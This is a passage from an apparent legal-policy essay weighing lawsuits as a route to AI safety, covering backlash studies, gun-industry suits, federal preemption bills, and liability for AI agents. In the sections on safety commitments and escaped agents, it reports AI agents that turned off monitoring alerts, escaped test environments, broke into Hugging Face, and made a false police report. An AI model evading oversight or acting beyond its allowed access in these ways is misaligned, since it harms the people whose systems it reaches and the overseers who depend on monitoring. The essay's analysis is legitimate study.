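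Keck's third reply is weaker because nobody can test how a different strategy would have worked in the 1990s. But he can fairly point out that no state legislature had passed even a limited partnership law before the Hawaii case.

### The abortion comparison

Critics of litigation often cite *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and usually argue that the Court cut short a peaceful political process and provoked decades of conflict. Greenhouse and Siegel (2011), in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, found that the conflict was already under way. The Catholic Church had organised against abortion reform in state legislatures, and in 1972 Republican strategists urged President Nixon to attack abortion in order to win Catholic voters from the Democrats. Yet in a Gallup poll that summer, 68 per cent of Republicans thought the decision should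 be left to a woman and her doctor, compared with 59 per cent of Democrats. Republicans did not become more likely than Democrats to oppose abortion until the late 1980s.

That delay is hard to explain if the ruling itself divided the parties. Competition for voters explains it better, and that can begin without any court ruling. Greenhouse and Siegel caution that conflict before *Roe* does not prove what caused conflict after it. *Roe* could still have made matters worse by giving opponents a national target.

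Siegel makes a related argument about marriage in *Community in Conflict*, that the fight over the courts helped change public opinion. On that view, some of the opposition came with getting people to argue about the subject at all.

### What the opinion studies found

Bishin and his co-authors ran the most direct test of whether a ruling turns the public against a cause. Over 12 days, they recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each to read one of four news stories. The stories were about a court legalising same-sex marriage in Oregon, the state's legislature legalising it, a gay pride parade, and, for comparison, gun control. They then asked participants how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them.

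*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) reports that news stories about gay rights produced no backlash, even among evangelical Christians, whether a court or a legislature had acted. In a second test, based on real news, people surveyed in the days after the US Supreme Court's two marriage rulings of June 2013 gave much the same answers as a separate sample surveyed before the rulings.

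Website volunteers are not typical Americans, and reading one invented article may have little effect on them. The team checked its results against large national surveys, which partly answers the first objection. The bigger limitation is that the study measured attitudes, and a ruling that changes nobody's mind can still lead existing opponents to donate, vote or put an amendment on the ballot. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, argues that leaders organising people who were already opposed better explain what looks like mass backlash. This is still backlash in the sense used here if the leaders would not have organised without the ruling, so the paper contradicts Klarman less than its tone suggests.

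The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied how people perceive public opinion. Before *Obergefell*, they ran an experiment with 1,673 participants, some of whom read that experts expected the Court to approve same-sex marriage, while others read that experts expected it to be rejected. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that those who expected approval gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage. Their own attitudes moved in the same direction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*.

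They also surveyed 1,063 people repeatedly between March and July 2015, before and after the real decision. Respondents' estimates of public support jumped right after the ruling and were still higher weeks later, among liberals and conservatives alike. Their personal opinions did not reliably change. This gives a campaign some reason for hope, since people often adjust their behaviour to what they think is normal. But the effect may depend on the ruling following public opinion. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues studied the 2022 decision that overturned *Roe*, using 5,489 interviews in three waves. Personal views on abortion again did not change, but people's estimates of public support for abortion rights rose.

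Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues (2019) found something closer to backlash in about a million responses, collected over 12 years, to tests of anti-gay bias on Project Implicit, a research website. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, bias had been stable or falling in the 35 states that legalised same-sex marriage before *Obergefell*, and it fell about twice as fast after legalisation. In the other 15 states, bias rose after the Supreme Court imposed the change.

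The McGill article attributes the improvement to state legislation, but courts had brought same-sex marriage to most of the 35 states. The article therefore compares states where the change came from within, or at least came earlier, with the states that had resisted longest and had it imposed on them. Hehman thinks falling bias may also make legalisation possible. Bias in the 15 states rose immediately after the ruling, but it is unclear whether the rise lasted long enough to meet Bishin's definition of backlash.

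Together, the studies suggest that a favourable ruling is unlikely to turn much of the public against a cause, but they are much less informative about AI. Few voters have a strong view on whether a chatbot is a product, so opposition to a ruling on that question would come mainly from companies and their lobbyists, who can fight it without a change in public opinion.

### The cities' suits against gun makers

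The closest example from industry regulation is the series of lawsuits that American cities began filing against the gun industry just as the states were finishing the tobacco agreement. New Orleans sued manufacturers in October 1998 because their guns lacked safety devices. Chicago sued two weeks later for $433 million, arguing that makers and dealers had created a public nuisance by flooding the suburbs with guns that ended up in the city. About 30 cities and counties followed. They wanted to recover the costs of policing and medical care, and many hoped the expense of defending so many cases would force the companies to change how they designed and sold guns.

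In March 2000 Smith & Wesson gave in and agreed with the Clinton administration and several cities to fit locks to its guns, develop models that only the owner could fire, and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its British parent sold it the next year for a fraction of what it had paid. No other large manufacturer signed the agreement.

No city in the campaign won a judgment. Some appeal courts, including the supreme courts of Ohio and Indiana, let cases continue, but Illinois's highest court threw out Chicago's suit in 2004. Legislatures reacted before most of the rulings. Georgia barred Atlanta's suit within days of its filing in 1999, Louisiana passed a law that ended New Orleans's suit, and more than 30 states protected the industry in some form by 2005.

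Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, by 65 votes to 31 in the Senate and 283 to 144 in the House. A similar bill had failed the year before because senators added gun-control measures to it. The act bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm caused by someone else's crime, and it ordered courts to dismiss pending cases immediately. Exceptions include cases where a seller knowingly breaks a law on gun sales or marketing, or where a gun is defective and the injury did not result from a deliberate crime.

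The act's findings make its motive explicit. They refer to suits by cities and states, and describe holding an industry liable for harm caused solely by others as "an abuse of the legal system". Without the lawsuits, the act would have had nothing to stop, so it is as clear a case of backlash as the Defense of Marriage Act. It was a response to the campaign rather than to any victory, so organisers cannot avoid this kind of backlash by losing or moving slowly.

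The tobacco companies had sought similar protection from Congress and failed to get it. Gun makers succeeded, most likely because they had millions of organised customers. Members of the National Rifle Association saw the suits as an attack on their right to own guns and voted accordingly, while smokers rarely voted to defend cigarette companies.

The act did not end every case. Federal judges used it to dismiss New York City's suit, but a suit filed by Gary, Indiana, in 1999 was still pending in 2024, when the state's legislature passed another law against it. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the act's exception for marketing violations and settled with the insurers of the gun maker Remington for $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states have written laws to fit that exception. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by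 Mexico.

### Proposals to override state AI laws

AI companies have asked Congress to protect them mostly from state statutes rather than from court rulings. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The House voted a day after Judge Conway let the Garcia case against Character.AI go ahead, but the ban was not a reaction to her ruling, because a committee had approved the text a week earlier. Supporters said they wanted to spare developers a patchwork of state laws, and the text exempted laws that apply to everybody. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one.

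The next, narrower attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. The draft would have displaced California's law on training-data summaries, which xAI is challenging in court, and absorbed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. State attorneys general could still have enforced the frontier safety standards. Obernolte said the aim was a clear federal framework that promotes innovation. Neither sponsor's statement mentioned lawsuits.

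A ban like this might still affect lawsuits. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes it as covering both the passage and enforcement of state laws. Florida's claim that OpenAI misled the public would probably survive, because a consumer statute does not single out AI development. Iowa's count over the testing of autonomous agents would be more vulnerable, since a court order on how to test models closely resembles regulation of development. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injury claims under judge-made law. A similar word in an AI statute could therefore end suits that its sponsors never mentioned.

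*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that senators were drafting their own bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It is unclear whether lawsuits influenced the decision to override state laws. The duty of care could help plaintiffs if the final text let them sue over a breach.

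The proposals drew organised opposition. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft's override of state laws a "generational mistake". In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed. By then, committees had passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

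By December the three leading bills on frontier AI, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, had all dropped the idea of preempting stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of the summer are a likelier cause than any court ruling.

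Industry money has also gone mainly toward opposing legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund that investors and an OpenAI co-founder set up in 2025 with more than $100 million, chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act, as its first target. So far there is no comparable effort against the attorneys general or the families who are suing.

### Shields from liability, and the opposite

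A few proposals do concern lawsuits directly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors in AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided that the developer publishes how the model works and what its limits are. Lummis said she wanted to make liability predictable, so the bill responds to the risk of future lawsuits rather than to a particular case. It would not protect the maker of a chatbot for teenagers. SB 813, a California bill from the same year that did not pass, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved outside body had certified their models. Its purpose was to reward certification.

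Companies are also writing bills. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn could forestall stronger regulation. This would be ordinary lobbying, not a response to a court victory.

More recent proposals mostly go the other way. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, 13 days after Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate committee. It would treat AI systems as products, which would answer the central question in the California cases, and let injured people sue developers in federal court. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act would make developers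 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as a break-in by an escaped agent.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and SB 243 has let users sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack required safeguards. Garcia campaigned for SB 243, so in this case a lawsuit helped produce a statute that supports later lawsuits.

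| Proposal | Main effect | Are lawsuits a stated motive? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | No | The Senate removed it |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Shield for makers of professional tools | Yes, as a risk to developers | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year override of state laws on development | No | Draft only |
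| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, override of state AI laws | Unclear | Not passed |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Federal product liability for AI | Yes, as a remedy | Not passed |
| House Democrat's draft, October 2026 | Easier claims for damages | Yes, as a remedy | Draft only |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability for unintended harm to third parties | Yes, as a remedy | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Federal regulator, stronger state laws stay | No | Not passed |

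The bills in Congress will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Trump administration may resist them. Charles (2026), in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, reports that Blanche thinks existing law is enough. If that view prevails, developers will not get immunity either, and courts will keep applying general consumer and injury law to AI.

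None of the proposals to override state AI laws or shield developers is clearly backlash against litigation. There has been little to react to, because the private suits and the states' suits against OpenAI have not yet produced a verdict. The first very large award against an AI company would better test whether court victories provoke a backlash, especially if it threatened a company whose shares millions of people owned through their pension funds. Those shareholders could give the industry something like the organised support that gun owners gave to gun makers.

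## Which AI safety questions courts can settle

A campaign that avoids a backlash still has to ask courts for something they can deliver. Critics of litigation argue that courts are slow, hear an unrepresentative set of disputes, usually act after harm has occurred, and depend on others to carry out their orders. Each objection is serious for some AI questions and minor for others.

### Slow courts and fast companies

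The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over training data in December 2023. In *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) counted more than 1,300 entries on the court's list of filings by May 2026, and the case was still not close to a judgment. In the first months of 2026, the list grew by nearly 200 entries, while Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion.

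Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, worries most that delay will influence how courts rule. Once much of the economy depends on AI models, a judge who doubts that training them was fair use will hesitate to rule it illegal. Wilf-Townsend hopes the developers win on fair use but thinks this is a bad way to decide the question. Delay can also hold AI back, for example when hospitals avoid useful tools because nobody knows who would be liable for a mistake.

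Courts can move quickly when asked to stop a government from doing something. A federal judge promptly blocked the Department of Defense from labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and xAI had its first answer in Minnesota four days after suing. A family seeking damages normally has to wait for a trial. Wilf-Townsend therefore wants judges to decide sooner on less evidence, and legislators to write clear rules or give the work to agencies and independent auditors. So far, Congress has not been quicker than the courts.

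The objection is strongest where a whole industry depends on the disputed practice, as with training on copyrighted books. It is much weaker where a company has broken its own promise, because few investors would openly rely on the company being free to break it.

### An unrepresentative set of cases

*Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) examines 14 private suits over generative AI that were pending in American courts in October 2023. Established authors and artists brought many of the suits, and a few courts heard most of them. A judge decides on the facts of one dispute, but the rule will also govern people with quite different facts. Getty's American complaint, for instance, set a football photograph beside a Stable Diffusion image in which one player's leg bent the wrong way. The distortion might sway a judge, though it has little to do with whether training infringes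 copyright. Existing precedents also exclude some harms. A judge dismissed programmers' privacy claims against GitHub, a site for sharing code, because they had not identified any private information that its AI tool had misused.

The chatbot suits have a similar bias. Most concern suicide, delusion or violence, since these leave a plaintiff with a terrible loss and a written record of the conversations. People who got slightly worse advice from a chatbot than a doctor would have given rarely sue. If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a product in a case about a teenager's death, the ruling would also apply to people who use it to check spreadsheets. Organisers can correct the bias by choosing cases deliberately, as the NAACP did, but they usually choose those with the most sympathetic facts and so may increase it.

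Solow-Niederman also sees advantages in litigation. Deciding a real dispute keeps judges from speculating, and a series of similar suits can put a problem on legislators' agenda even if the plaintiffs lose. She suggests that more litigation may be the remedy for bad AI rulings, presumably because courts would then hear from more kinds of plaintiffs.

Suits can also force companies to disclose documents. When three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, they knew of one collection of pirated books. Evidence Anthropic had to hand over showed it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, which led to the $1.5 billion settlement. However, judges often let companies keep such evidence secret, and a company can sometimes avoid a question by giving up a procedural advantage. In the Walters defamation case, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to name the members of the company behind it, which would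 have shown whether the case belonged in federal court. OpenAI went back to state court rather than name them.

### Suing after the harm

A suit for damages comes too late for the person already hurt, but the prospect of paying should make companies careful beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out a limit to this in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident has probability p and would cause losses of L, and the company has assets of A, then

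expected harm = p × L, but expected liability = p × min(L, A).

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but because the company cannot pay more than it is worth, its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $10 billion on removing the risk. Insurance does not solve the problem at this scale. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

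For ordinary accidents, acting later than legislators also gives courts an advantage. Legislators have to guess which precautions will matter, while a judge applying a duty of reasonable care can consider what companies have learned since. OpenAI can argue that nobody foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but a developer whose agents do the same thing in 2027 can't make that argument.

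### Who carries out the order

The best-known case against relying on courts is *The Hollow Hope* (1991), by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. He argued that American courts almost never bring about major social reform by themselves, because constitutional rights cover only part of what reformers want, judges seldom go much further than the other branches of government will accept, and courts have no staff or money to carry out their rulings. His main evidence is the share of black children in 11 Southern states who went to school with white children.

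| School year | Share |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1965–66 | 6.1% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32% |
| 1970–71 | 86% |
| 1972–73 | 91% |

Almost ten years after *Brown*, only about one black child in 80 in the South had a white schoolmate. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated districts, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased school funding, so districts that stayed segregated risked losing substantial sums. Rosenberg concluded that Congress and the president had desegregated the schools and that the courts alone had achieved almost nothing.

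His critics answer that the biggest jump, from 32 to 86 per cent, followed Supreme Court rulings that districts needed plans that worked (1968) and must desegregate at once (1969). Officials enforcing the 1964 Act had also taken their definition of unlawful segregation largely from the courts. The historian David Garrow added in 1994 that *Brown* had encouraged activists. Four days after the ruling, a future organiser of the Montgomery bus boycott warned the city's mayor that one might come. Rosenberg had found little sign of such influence in the newspapers of the time. Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) found that American campaigners for equal pay lost important cases but used the publicity to recruit members and win pay rises from employers.

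The figures on schools support the view that the courts could not desegregate the South without Congress's money, but that federal officials might have accepted token changes if the courts had not been involved.

An order against an AI developer is easier to enforce than one against thousands of school boards. A judge can impose daily fines on a handful of companies until they obey, and American developers cannot ignore American courts the way Clearview ignored European regulators. The judicial caution Rosenberg describes is a bigger problem, because some AI plaintiffs want orders that no legislature has come close to approving.

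### Five criteria for a test case

The objections suggest five things to look for in a question before taking it to court:

1. Clear legal text, so that the judge does not have to invent the rule.
2. A willing plaintiff, who has the right to sue and a reason to want a ruling.
3. Facts that the plaintiff can prove now, without predicting what a future model will do.
4. A workable order, which the judge can state precisely and somebody can check.
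5. An appeal route to a court whose ruling binds others.

Three questions about AI safety do very differently on these criteria.

### Is a published safety commitment enforceable?

AI developers publish documents about how they test models and what would stop them from releasing one. A reader has no contract with the company, so the natural legal basis for a suit over a broken commitment is consumer law. Since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission has treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers, even if no law required it to have one. Many states, including Florida, tell their courts to give weight to the Commission's reading of the equivalent federal law when they apply state consumer law.

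Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The best argument for enforcement is that the company chose the words and benefited from them. The Florida Attorney General's complaint begins by contradicting OpenAI's web page for parents with the words "Not so". *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is a helpful precedent. A California resident accused Nike of lying about conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and California's Supreme Court held 4–3 that Nike's letters and press statements were commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision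 but dismissed the case without ruling, and the parties settled.

A developer's best defence is that its safety framework describes intentions. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, ruling that such codes are "inherently aspirational". A promise also doesn't become a lie merely because the company later changes its mind, so the state would have to show that the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after dropping it. SB 53 weakens this defence by making compliance a duty, but a developer can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

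The wording of the commitment will therefore decide many of these cases. "We take safety seriously" is a boast. "We will not release a model above this risk level without these safeguards" is a promise, and a plaintiff has to prove that the company broke it or never meant to keep it. "We ran this test before release" is a statement of fact that can be checked against the company's records. Evidence against a company's claims may also come from its public disclosures. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

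Florida's requests also show why precise wording matters. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, which ordinarily requires proof that OpenAI knew a statement was false. Florida also seeks an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. A judge would struggle to enforce that order because "safe" has no agreed meaning, but could easily check whether the company had run a named test. The judge could also order outside audits, as the Commission did for 20 years in its 2011 privacy settlement with Google.

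No court is reported to have decided whether an AI developer's safety framework is enforceable. At most, a state could establish that specific published commitments count as factual statements under its consumer law, and California could also establish that its attorney general can hold a developer to its framework. A developer could respond by promising less. California's SB 53 limits this by requiring a framework, but it leaves most of the content to the developer.

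### May a court halt training until safeguards exist?

Two current cases bear directly on which AI safety questions courts can settle. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the temporary injunction Florida requested against OpenAI in September would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from running research into them.

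The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No statute mentions most of these, so the plaintiffs have to argue that general legal language covers them. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The wording of these allegations closely follows California's definition of a nuisance.

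Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. Federal courts have become stricter, and the doctors who challenged mifepristone lost partly because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that kind of claim. This is a good reason to file in state court. The nonprofits ask for an injunction rather than damages, so the companies cannot end the case simply by paying them.

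The plaintiffs' strongest argument is that no payment could make up for a catastrophe, and that the defendants themselves warn of one. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In 2008, a suit in Hawaii sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The physicists in charge denied that there was any danger, and an appeals court found it too speculative to give anyone the right to sue. In the AI case, the defendants describe the danger to their own investors, which makes it harder for a judge to dismiss.

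The companies can answer that a warning about future models does not prove that the next training run is dangerous. The judge would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, then weigh that prediction against a very large and certain loss to the companies and their customers. California judges may also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law in cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, which they regard as the legislature's job. The companies would also argue, as xAI did in Colorado, that building a model is a form of expression.

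Judges have stopped dangerous projects, most readily when a statute required it. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have wiped out a small fish that the Endangered Species Act protected. Congress exempted the dam the next year. Where the law is general and the danger uncertain, judges have been more cautious. In 1974 a federal judge closed a Minnesota iron-ore plant that was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of some towns' drinking water. An appeals court suspended the closure within two days. It later agreed that the dumping must stop but gave the company time to find another site, and the dumping went on until 1980.

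In the closest AI ruling, in March 2025, a judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics because the music publishers' request was too broad and they had not shown irreparable harm, according to the trade publication Sustainable Tech Partner. Florida has a better chance on irreparable harm, because courts generally presume it when a state enforces its own statute. A resident of Hawaii also sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until it was safer, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but no order is known to have followed. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were wary of suits like these.

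Even a sympathetic judge would find the order hard to write, because it would have to define "more capable" and "safeguards" and say who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards and better alignment. A pause is therefore possible, and a judge could make the order a little easier to write by starting from OpenAI's own conditions. The company can reply that the order is unnecessary, but it could end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

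A win could establish at most that a judge in one state may temporarily stop named companies from training, on the evidence then available. Developers outside the case could continue. A court order would at least protect companies that obeyed it from antitrust claims like the one already filed over a coordinated slowdown.

### Who answers for an agent that escaped?

When an AI agent breaks out of a test and damages somebody's systems, the injured party's most obvious claim is negligence. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a loss that it could have foreseen. Laws against hacking fit less well. The US federal law allows victims to sue but requires intentional access, and it is unclear whether a model's purpose counts as its developer's intention. The rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs also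 fits poorly, because a program is not an employee.

California's AB 316 stops a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. A case about an escaped test agent is simpler than one about a product on the market, because no customer gave the agent instructions and the developer had sole control of the test.

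The defence can point to OpenAI's account that the agents reached Hugging Face through stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, though California calls the attack foreseeable. OpenAI's reply that other labs have the same problem does not decide the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. The court found the owners at fault even though most tugs had no such radios, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

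A plaintiff could also ask for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless. American courts apply a narrower rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. One of the main factors is whether reasonable care could remove the risk. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway wagon near Chicago, because care could have prevented the leak.

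To avoid strict liability under that factor, a developer has to argue that good containment works, and the plaintiff will then ask why the developer did not use any. If the developer instead says that no containment is reliable, that strengthens the case for strict liability. The four nonprofits already allege that no reliable method of control exists.

Finding a plaintiff with a large enough loss is harder than proving what happened. The nonprofits' complaint mentions an attempt to get into the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to an Australian health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. Few of these would have cost the victim much, and Walker and Lotz report that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A hacked company may also prefer to settle quietly with a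 business partner. California law often denies compensation for purely financial losses. After the huge 2015 gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover lost earnings in negligence unless the leak had also injured people or damaged property. To recover its expenses in negligence, a company that spent weeks checking its servers would have to show that the intrusion had damaged them.

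No court has yet ruled on who is liable for damage caused by an AI agent that escapes its test environment. A plaintiff's win could establish at most that developers owe a duty of care to strangers whose computers their test agents reach, or that they are liable however careful they were. Neither ruling would specify how to build a test environment. But negligence law is similar in every American state and in other common-law countries, so an appeal ruling could influence courts in many more places than a ruling based on a local statute.

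### The best question for a campaign

| Criterion | Published commitments | Halting training | Escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear legal text | Good, especially in California | Poor, only general words | Fair, old rules on new facts |
| Willing plaintiff | Good, state attorneys general | Fair, nonprofits' right to sue is open to dispute | Fair, victims may settle or have small losses |
| Provable facts | Good, for specific claims | Poor, depends on future models | Good, if the logs survive |
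| Workable order | Good, for specific claims | Poor, key terms undefined | Good, mainly damages |
| Appeal route | Fair, a settlement is likely first | Good, either side can appeal at once | Fair, a settlement is likely first |

Published commitments suit a coordinated campaign best because the same documents reach users in every state, the attorneys general already work together, and similar statutes give courts a reason to follow one another. The main danger is a settlement before any appeal court has ruled. An attorney general could reduce this risk by asking early for a narrow ruling on whether a named commitment is a statement of fact that the state can enforce. The campaign should start with claims about tests that a company said it had already run, because these are the hardest to defend as statements of hope.

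A case about an escaped agent could set the more valuable precedent, since it would apply to developers who promise nothing. But organisers cannot choose when an agent will escape or whom it will hurt, and a weak first case could leave a bad rule behind. They can prepare by asking victims to preserve their records and by waiting for a case that involves physical damage or a serious breach of personal data. A halt to training scores worst because it would require the most from judges and has the least law to support it. Such a case would probably lose, and a broad ruling that general consumer or nuisance law does not cover the development of AI models could also damage the stronger claims.
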